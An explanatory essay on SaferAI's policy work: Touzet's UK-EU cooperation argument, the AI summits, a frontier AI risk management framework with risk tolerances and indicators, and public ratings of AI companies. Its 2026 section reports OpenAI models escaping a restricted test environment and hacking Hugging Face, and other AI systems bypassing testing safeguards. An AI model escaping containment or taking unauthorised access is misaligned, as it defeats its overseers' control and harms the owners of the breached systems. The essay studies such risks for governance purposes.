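# Chloé Touzet on frontier AI risk management and the EU AI Act

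## Chloé Touzet and her case for UK-EU cooperation on AI safety

Chloé Touzet is head of policy at SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that works on managing risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to her OECD.AI profile, she runs its policy outreach to get policymakers in France, in Europe and internationally to promote proper risk management by the companies that develop and deploy such models. RUSI's biography of her also lists policy research as part of the job.

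Touzet co-wrote two works on frontier AI, both published in 2025. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is a paper on how AI developers could adopt the risk management practices of established industries. The other, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, is a commentary she wrote with SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It is her job to promote SaferAI's many other publications, but other people wrote them.

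Touzet's earlier work was on taxes, jobs and welfare. In her Oxford doctoral thesis in political economy, *The politics of negative expansion* (2019), she asked why left-wing governments in France and Britain in the 2000s went against both countries' traditions by supporting people on low incomes with tax credits instead of benefits. She also spent five years as a policy researcher at the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly rich member countries, where she began working on AI in the labour market. For *Using AI to support people with disability in the labour market*, which she wrote alone, she drew on interviews with more than 70 stakeholders about what AI tools could do for disabled workers and how they could make matters worse. AAATE, a European association for assistive technology, still described her as an OECD researcher in a November 2023 conference report, *OECD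 research on AI for labour market accessibility*. She probably changed jobs between then and February 2025, when the framework paper came out. European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Austria, listed her as a speaker for SaferAI in 2025 and 2026.

Campos was still running SaferAI in August 2025, when he described its work in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). He said it advised governments, state AI safety institutes and companies, and had helped the Emirati firm G42 write its risk management framework. Henry Papadatos is now executive director. BlueDot Impact's *Inside SaferAI*, the announcement of a talk by Papadatos, lists four streams of work. In one, researchers estimate the real-world harm that could follow from AI-assisted hacking, from AI help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over AI systems. In another, staff advise leading AI companies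 on their safety policies and also publish ratings of those policies, which is a slightly awkward combination. In a third, they help write European and international technical standards. Touzet works in the fourth, the policy stream, which deals with the EU, the OECD, the G7 and "middle powers", countries that have significant diplomatic influence but are not superpowers.

### From Bletchley to Paris

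The RUSI commentary responds to the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and its complaint depends on what two earlier summits had begun. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and focused it on the most advanced models and the chance that they would make cyberattacks and bioweapons easier or escape human control. According to the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in another RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), governments wanted the series to build a scientific consensus on the risks, through a panel that would write an International AI Safety Report. They also wanted a place where companies could present and improve their safety measures, and a start to cooperation on dangers that cross borders.

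At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the panel presented an interim report, and AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. The promise was voluntary, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025.

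The EU was meanwhile legislating through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the risks those models pose. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code was still a draft when the delegates met in Paris.

### The argument of the commentary

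Campos and Touzet grant that the Paris summit succeeded as a fundraiser, but they object that France dropped the work of Bletchley and Seoul. The organisers invited 100 countries and added days of scientific and cultural events. They sidelined the hundred scientists behind the International AI Safety Report and gave companies no slot in the programme to follow up on the Seoul promise. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the report was discussed in a back room, while participating organisations hastily arranged sessions on company frameworks in hotels around the city. Both accounts come from people who wanted a summit about safety, but they agree on the facts, which support the charge that Paris did not continue the earlier summits' work. It is less clear whether this did lasting damage, since companies kept publishing frameworks.

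In the commentary, Campos and Touzet argued that the timing made it worse. Capabilities were advancing quickly, researchers were still far from being able to control AI systems reliably, and an investment race had begun: OpenAI had announced a $500 billion data-centre project, the Bank of China had pitched $137 billion for AI infrastructure, and France committed $112 billion at the summit. Campos and Touzet feared an "AI safety winter", in which safety work would stall while money kept going into AI. The phrase plays on "AI winter", the field's name for periods when funding and interest fell sharply.

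They saw three reasons for hope. First, side events around the summit showed a year of progress in research on AI risk management. *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025) summarises one of them, a roundtable that the French group Renaissance Numérique held with Microsoft and Impact AI on what AI evaluation could learn from high-stakes industries. Second, they saw promising steps towards sound risk management in the early drafts of the EU's Code of Practice, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had proposed a European AI research council modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Third, Britain had refused to sign the summit declaration.

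The argument relies heavily on that refusal, perhaps too heavily. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with harder questions of national security. Campos and Touzet read the refusal, together with Britain's continued funding of its AI Security Institute (a state body that tests advanced models), as willingness "to defend the Bletchley legacy". This reading is plausible, but the United States also refused to sign, which observers attributed partly to the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion. It is also much easier for a government to reject a weak text than to commit to a strong one.

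Campos and Touzet base their main proposal on these parallel moves. They call for a UK-EU "AI risk management bloc" whose two members would present themselves as "safe AI champions". The two fit together well, since the EU had legal power over any developer that wanted access to its market and Britain had expertise in testing. Campos and Touzet concede that the two could not settle international AI governance alone. They leave open what the members would owe each other, such as whether Britain would adopt rules like the EU's, or whether the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, would rely on British test results.

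Ó hÉigeartaigh shared this disappointment but wanted Britain to work first with the United States. He argued that any realistic international cooperation needs American buy-in, and that the two countries had the strongest technical expertise and most of the leading companies. They would start with a narrow security agenda and bring in allies later. The choice between the two partners depends on whether a group without the United States can influence companies that are mostly American. The EU can, to the extent that those companies want to sell in Europe, but it has much less influence over what they do with a model before release.

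The commentary also proposes that future summits run on two tracks, an idea Campos and Touzet credit to an Oxford report. One track would cover the governance of frontier AI and the other would cover the uses of advanced AI in the public interest, with a larger set of participants. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals, because combining extreme risk with growth, inclusion and social harms would confuse separate issues and set their advocates against each other. Two tracks would avoid some of that confusion, though the host government would still decide which one to give more prominence.

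### The Geneva precedent

If the summits can't be fixed, Campos and Touzet suggest a new forum modeled on early nuclear diplomacy. Governments then sent technical experts to share knowledge about the safe civilian use of nuclear energy, especially at the 1955 Geneva conference. According to the commentary, these exchanges drew attention to nuclear safety, led to a permanent international forum during the Cold War, and gave rival governments a productive way to discuss both civilian and military dangers.

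The precedent shows that rivals can hold useful technical talks while arming against each other. It is weaker evidence that the Geneva conference led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957. President Eisenhower had proposed such an agency in December 1953, twenty months before the delegates met, and governments were already negotiating over it. The conference may still have helped to establish the agency.

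A more awkward problem with the sharing is that reactors and the training to run them have military as well as civilian uses. Critics of the "Atoms for Peace" policy of those years hold that it helped some countries move towards nuclear weapons. India is the standard example. Homi Bhabha, who led the Indian nuclear programme, presided over the Geneva conference. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Scholars still argue over how often civilian help has had this effect, but the Indian case shows that a technical exchange can do harm even when its stated purpose is harmless.

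How far the criticism applies to AI depends on what governments would exchange. Methods for estimating risk, incident reports and rules for independent testing would do little to help someone build a more dangerous model. Detailed results on how a model gained access to a computer network, or how testers got past its safeguards, might help considerably. The commentary does not discuss the difference in who holds the knowledge. In 1955 governments owned nearly all of the relevant knowledge and could decide to share it. Private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, so an AI equivalent of the Geneva conference would have to include them. Inspection would also be harder, because a copied model leaves no trail comparable to that of uranium or plutonium.

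### The case for Paris, and the American objection

The French organisers saw breadth as the purpose of their summit and presented the event as AI's counterpart to the UN climate conferences, where nearly every government has a seat. On this view, a technology that will reach every economy should concern more than a few governments and laboratories, and investment and public benefit deserve at least as much time as remote catastrophes. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and the organisers played down what they called "exaggerated anxieties" about AI. President Macron also wanted a European path between American and Chinese leadership, which would require money. Some people in the industry were similarly impatient with talk of danger. *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), a letter published by the training company DeepLearning.AI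 in the week of the summit, argued that AI "isn't inherently unsafe" and that people should speak of responsible AI instead.

This is a good argument for adding a second, wider forum, but not for closing the first, and the two-track proposal more or less takes that position. The wider agenda also did less for present-day problems than one might expect. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" as well.

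The American objection is more fundamental because it applies to international rules in any format. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and then attacked countries that wanted to impose burdensome regulation. Washington's priority was to build faster. According to GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and gave it a mission that included enhancing American innovation. That weakened one of the institutions that Ó hÉigeartaigh's Anglo-American plan relied on.

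Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a Politico report that in autumn 2026 Washington still opposed international regulation on the grounds that it would hold back innovation, and that President Trump had called existential risk from AI a "hoax". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. Regulation may build trust among customers, but that does not address the worry about competitors in countries without such rules. The Commission shared this worry. The same newsletter cites New York Times reporting that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more heavily, given the possible disadvantage if other countries did not follow.

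### What happened by the end of 2026

Outside Washington, the political winter was short, and incidents seem to have done more to end it than the design of any summit. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ó hÉigeartaigh had correctly suggested after the Paris summit that a major security incident might draw more attention to AI risk.

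On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It asks UN member states only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. The first signatories included leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, among them Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Britain, France, the United States and China were not among the first signatories.

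France then changed course. On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and its signatories commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Campos and Touzet had accused the 2025 summit, which Macron also hosted, of abandoning something close to this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that ten AI companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Only six countries signed. Britain again did not, nor did the United States, China, Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

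The Commission kept pushing for a global agreement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a Financial Times report that Brussels hoped the Democrats' victory in the November midterms would make such an agreement easier to reach. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups urged EU leaders to back a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

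Britain did take up AI safety again, as the commentary had hoped, but independently. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham pitched the country as an "honest broker" of a global deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Mediating between parties is a different role from leading a bloc with one of them. On 12 November Britain signed a statement of intent with Norway, which is outside the EU, that covers closer work on model testing. The statement is not binding, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

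Burnham set out the fullest British plan on 30 November in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposing a "Manchester Compact" to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries and said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. This offer of technical help is closer to the Geneva model than anything else governments proposed in 2026.

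Much of the compact matches the call that von der Leyen had signed in September, so Britain and the EU now want many of the same things from AI companies. But they have not formed the bloc that Campos and Touzet imagined. The EU already has an AI law and is looking for partners. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain wants an international agreement before a dedicated AI law of its own, and is seeking that agreement in the G20, which includes the United States and China.

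## Managing frontier AI risk as aviation and nuclear power do

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* came out in February 2025. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos led the work, and Fabien Roger, Chloé Touzet, Otter Quarks and Malcolm Murray co-wrote it. They begin by criticizing AI companies for inventing risk management from scratch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework by then, but these frameworks mostly ignored methods that other dangerous industries had refined over decades, and didn't clearly explain why.

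Campos and colleagues describe three gaps. The companies had not stated a risk tolerance, a level of risk they must not exceed. They also did not estimate risk in numbers, even roughly, and had no systematic way of identifying risks. Campos and colleagues worry most about the missing tolerance, because without a fixed limit, risk can rise a little with each new model while the safeguards fall behind, and nobody can say when it became too high. They draw on two earlier reviews of company policies, one by SaferAI itself.

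### Finding the risks

Risk identification is the first of the framework's four parts. Developers begin with the risks that researchers have already catalogued. They may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they must record why. Testers inside and outside the company then do open-ended red teaming, which means probing the model without a fixed list of dangers. They might notice, for example, that a model can now take in very long documents, so even if it learned little about dangerous biology in training, it could still help someone who gives it the right papers.

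Developers then build risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, with a probability estimated for each step. Nuclear engineers build theirs from two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst coolant pipe, and branches at each safety system that may work or fail. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to break down harmful scenarios, such as a criminal group's attack on a company, in the same way until they can measure each step.

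### From a tolerance to a rule for stopping

In the second part, analysis and evaluation, developers set the risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. If they can't quantify the severity, they may describe the harm in words and give its probability. One of the paper's examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Its example of a mature limit comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure (one that prevents safe flight and landing) per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

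Developers can't directly measure an AI model's yearly probability of causing a disaster, so they have to translate the risk tolerance into things they can measure. A Key Risk Indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A Key Control Indicator (KCI) measures how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get past them. Developers set KRI and KCI thresholds in pairs, so that if a model reaches a KRI threshold, its safeguards must meet the matching KCI threshold. The risk model connects the two by giving the harm to expect from a certain level of ability under a certain level of protection. Any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold therefore determine the third. If a developer can't meet the required KCI threshold, it must stop development until it can.

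In the paper's fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, must maintain "security level 3" to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage under 1% a year. (The text reads "below $500M", evidently a slip.) Security levels describe how well a company protects a model from theft. A real rule would need a second KCI, because preventing theft doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing the model.

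An invented example with rounder numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a criminal group attempts a certain attack in a given year, a 0.4 chance that the model's help suffices to carry it out, and a 0.1 chance that the target's defences fail:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2% a year

The developer has to bring the middle figure below 0.2 to get the risk under a tolerance of 1%, so its safeguards must block more than half of the model's help. If the next version does better on the hacking test and experts raise the middle figure to 0.8, the risk without safeguards doubles to 4%, and the safeguards must block more than three quarters of the help. Here the test score is the KRI and the share of help blocked is the KCI.

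The calculation also works in reverse. If the best available safeguards block 60% of the help, the developer can't go ahead with a model whose middle figure is 0.5 or higher. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation for the worst risks, because developers have few safeguards against them and can mostly vary only how capable the model is.

### Treatment and governance

In the third part, risk treatment, developers put the safeguards in place and keep checking them. Containment measures control who can access the model, for instance by isolating the computers that store it. Deployment measures, such as filters on user requests and customer identity checks, limit what people can do with it.

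Some models will be too capable for tests to show that they are harmless. For these models, the authors want "assurance processes" that give positive evidence that a model will not cause harm. A possible KCI is the share of the neural network that researchers can reverse-engineer. No such process gave strong guarantees for large language models in early 2025, so the authors ask companies for a credible plan to develop one. This is in slight tension with their own rule that a developer must stop if it can't meet a KCI.

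Unlike an aircraft, which poses little danger until it flies, an AI model could escape its developers' control during training. Campos and colleagues therefore want companies to monitor both indicators throughout training and after release. They also want testers to look for the upper limit of what a model can do, with as much effort as a real attacker would make.

The fourth part, governance, determines who makes decisions and who checks them. A named senior manager is responsible for each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges those managers but is not responsible for any risks, and a committee of the board oversees them all. Internal auditors report to the board so that the managers they audit can't pressure them. Employees need to be able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and the company should disclose the risks its products pose to society. Banks and listed companies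 already work much like this, and governance is probably the easiest part of the framework to copy.

### Who sets the limit, and who enforces it

Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, because it represents the risk that society is willing to accept. Unlike aircraft makers, who do not choose their own acceptable rate of catastrophic failure, AI developers in effect set their own tolerance, since any choice of safeguards implies accepting some risk. Outsiders couldn't tell how much risk that was. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want each company to consult the public, publish its own figure and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

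A regulator would also have to divide the risk tolerance among companies. If ten developers each ran an independent 1% annual risk of the same kind of disaster, the chance of at least one would be almost 10% a year.

A company probably would not stop when the framework requires it to. A developer that pauses may lose customers and investors to rivals, and its board answers to those investors. The developer could also avoid stopping, less visibly, by revising its risk model. In the invented example, if its analysts decide that defences fail 5% of the time instead of 10%, the estimated risk falls from 2% to 1%, and the safeguards need to reduce it very little further. The analysts could do this without lying, because there would be little evidence for either figure. So besides a regulator to set the limit, someone independent has to check the calculation.

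Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts. Four of the paper's eleven authors work at SaferAI, though Touzet is not an author. The paper argues that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models with independent information. The paper also warns that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it, a combination close to SaferAI's own mix of advice and ratings.

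### Planning ahead of the training run

The framework puts most of the work before the final training run because some safeguards, especially strong containment, take a long time to build, and because a company is under less pressure to cut corners when its release date is far off. At this stage, the company can build its risk models, set its risk tolerance and choose its thresholds. It can also predict which thresholds the new model will cross by using scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance. Open-ended red teaming and measuring the KRIs are left for later.

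This plan requires developers to predict their models' abilities reasonably well, and the record is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same month as the framework, solved about 20% of Cybench. By the autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60%, the score in the paper's fictional example. A company that had adopted that example as its rule would have had well under a year to reach security level 3.

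Specialists underestimate AI progress too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" about a month later. METR measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

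Developers can plan for fast progress if it follows a steady trend, by extrapolating the trend and leaving a margin. It is harder to plan around the difficulty of measuring progress. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 working hours and easily cost over a million dollars.

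Once models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep improving. A key risk indicator based on that test can then no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The framework lets developers revise their thresholds when they find something unexpected during training, but that moves the hardest decisions back to when the pressure to release is strongest, which early planning was supposed to avoid.

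### Can anyone calculate the risk?

A limit as precise as 1% a year may rest on estimates that are little better than guesses. Campos and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand in detail how AI could cause real-world harm, and that current methods can't rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. The whole mechanism depends on that link between thresholds and risk. Aviation regulators had decades of accident statistics to work from, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

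*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (December 2025), by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, argues that numbers are useful even when they are uncertain. Analysts can use them to rank scenarios, to find the step at which AI adds most to the danger, and to state how unsure they are. They can also compare an estimate with new evidence and correct it. But the paper warns against "quantitative bias", the habit of giving a figure too much weight because it looks precise. Touzet, its lead author, also co-wrote two companion papers.

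They also complicate the comparison with aviation and nuclear power, because neither industry relies on probabilities alone. Nuclear regulators require a plant to withstand a fixed list of severe accidents. For example, its cooling must work after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them.

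Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both approaches, and that for some extremely severe harms the probability "must be zero". This is a stricter standard than aviation's, because the engine test shows that an aircraft can cope with one defined failure, not that it will never crash. They accept that developers can't currently prove that an AI system meets this standard. Developers train AI models on data instead of designing them part by part, and they can't list every way a model might fail. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, AI developers have to rely more on probability estimates than nuclear plants do, with far less data to support them.

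### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

SaferAI's main attempt to produce such estimates is about hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Touzet is one of its twenty authors. The method comes from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

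For each kind of attack, the team estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They multiplied these to get the expected damage per year in dollars. To estimate the chance of success, the team split an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumed that the attack succeeds only if every step does.

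They first used past incidents and industry data to fill in the figures for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. Then they asked how each figure would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular test task. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities, so the two tests served as KRIs.

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. They worked alone, then discussed their differences in a workshop and revised their answers. A full set was 50 estimates per person, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and each estimate came with a range and a rationale. This was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer simulation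 then drew repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

Expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, because models could already research victims and write personalised emails. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios. Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall probably comes from the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

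The differences between the human and the simulated experts matter more than any of these results. Their probability estimates differed by only about 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70%. When the team calculated the total increase in risk for the ransomware scenario, the figure based on the human estimates could be more than ten times the figure based on the simulated ones. The human experts were not always consistent either. One gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

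Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree. A tenfold disagreement would make a threshold almost meaningless. In the invented example, it would turn a 2% risk into 20%, and the safeguards would have to block 95% of the AI's help instead of half. The nine risk models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards. They estimate how ability translates into harm but not how much a given KCI would reduce that harm, although the framework needs both estimates.

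Jackson and colleagues explain why better data may not solve this soon. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there are no such records for a catastrophe that has not happened, and waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Most current models also treat their estimates as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Correcting for this is laborious, since a model with ten estimates has 45 pairs that might be related. More detail can even do harm, because it can make results that depend on poorly grounded assumptions look accurate.

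Analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios, so workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk. But a regulator needs an upper bound to enforce a risk tolerance. Lower bounds are more useful for choosing between safeguards, because two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard helps most.

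The participants expected the field to need several competing risk models, as climate science does, and to update them when a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack appears. They also thought researchers could check parts of a risk model without waiting for a disaster, using studies in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with unrestricted access to an AI and researchers measure how much it improves their performance. Such a study could test the 0.4 in the invented example, the chance that the AI's help suffices, but not the 0.5, which depends on what criminals decide to do.

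## SaferAI's public ratings of AI companies

SaferAI published its first ratings of AI companies' risk management in October 2024, four months before the framework paper came out. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, quotes Campos as saying that the ratings would "fill a hole" until governments did their own assessments. Safety frameworks are long and each company uses its own terms, so investors, officials and customers can't easily tell whose promises are stronger. A common score lets them compare companies and gives the lowest-rated one a reason to catch up. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about the first edition, adds that companies don't justify the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, so critics have no reasoning to dispute.

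### Two editions and a study

In the first edition, SaferAI rated six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and the French company Mistral "very weak". xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management.

For the second edition, in July 2025, SaferAI switched to percentages and 65 criteria. TIME reported scores of 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. SaferAI rated twelve companies in all and found all of them weak or very weak, according to the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that publishes its own index.

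Anthropic's rating fell nine points in nine months, from 2.2 out of 5 (equivalent to 44%), while Meta's rose from 14%, but the scores are not directly comparable because SaferAI changed its test. In 2024 it looked at everything a company published, including research papers and reports on individual models. In 2025 it looked only at safety frameworks, and it added governance, which it had first left out for fear of counting the same strengths twice. Some of Anthropic's fall was real. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, the company withdrew a commitment to have protection against insider threats in place for models of that level, which Campos called "very bad process".

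The fullest account of the method is a study that Stelling, Murray, Galizzi, Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. Touzet is not a co-author, and neither TIME's coverage of the ratings nor Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) mentions her. She is connected to the ratings indirectly, because Stelling and colleagues derived their criteria from the framework paper she co-wrote.

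### How the scoring works

Each criterion has a checklist. A company's framework gets 0% on a criterion it ignores and 10% for a bare acknowledgement, then 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% as the commitment becomes more detailed, and 100% if it could hardly be better. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four dimensions, which match the four parts of the framework. One researcher scored governance, another scored the rest, and two more then reviewed every score. The team published more than 100,000 words explaining the scores, so anyone can dispute a particular mark. But because the reviewers checked existing scores, the process doesn't show how often two people scoring separately would agree.

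Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, and the authors chose the weights within it according to how important they thought each criterion was. The score of G42, the Emirati firm, shows how this works. On audit, G42 received 90% for promising annual external audits and 25% for internal ones, an average of 57.5%. Audit makes up a fifth of governance. The other parts are decision-making (54%, with a weight of 25%), advice and challenge (25%, weight 20%), oversight by the board or a similar body (0%, weight 20%), culture (47%, weight 10%) and transparency (72%, weight 5%):

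0.25 × 54 + 0.20 × 25 + 0.20 × 57.5 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 47 + 0.05 × 72 ≈ 38

The average of G42's four dimensions is then (17 + 18 + 24 + 38) ÷ 4, or about 24%.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
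| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The weights don't quite match SaferAI's priorities. In its post on the first edition, SaferAI calls risk tolerance and analysis the most important part of risk management, but the two criteria that cover setting a tolerance with probabilities are together worth only 4.7 points out of 100. G42 got 2.25 points just for promising external audits. Averaging also lets a company offset a missing part with points from another. The parts of the framework depend on each other, though, so even a well-staffed risk committee can't enforce a limit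 the company never set.

Small differences in rank mean little. For example, Meta got 50% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short. If the scorers had given it the next lower mark, 25%, Meta's overall score would have dropped by 0.8 points, most of its lead over Google DeepMind.

### Where the frameworks are weakest

The median score was 18%, and no company exceeded 50% in any dimension. Risk analysis and evaluation was the weakest area, with ten of the twelve companies below 22%. None of the twelve expresses its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. OpenAI comes fairly close. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company sets a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such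 as a maximum share of attempts that get past them.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. In governance, such a company would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so good practices exist that most companies haven't adopted. In risk analysis and evaluation, it would score only 39%, and the researchers suspect that some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

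This is a useful way to answer a company that calls the criteria unrealistic, although it assumes that one firm could combine every company's best promises. Companies outside the five leading developers hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The paper suggests that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

### Promises and conduct

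A company can get a high score by writing down the right commitments, even if it doesn't keep them. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. A draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, had no such thresholds.

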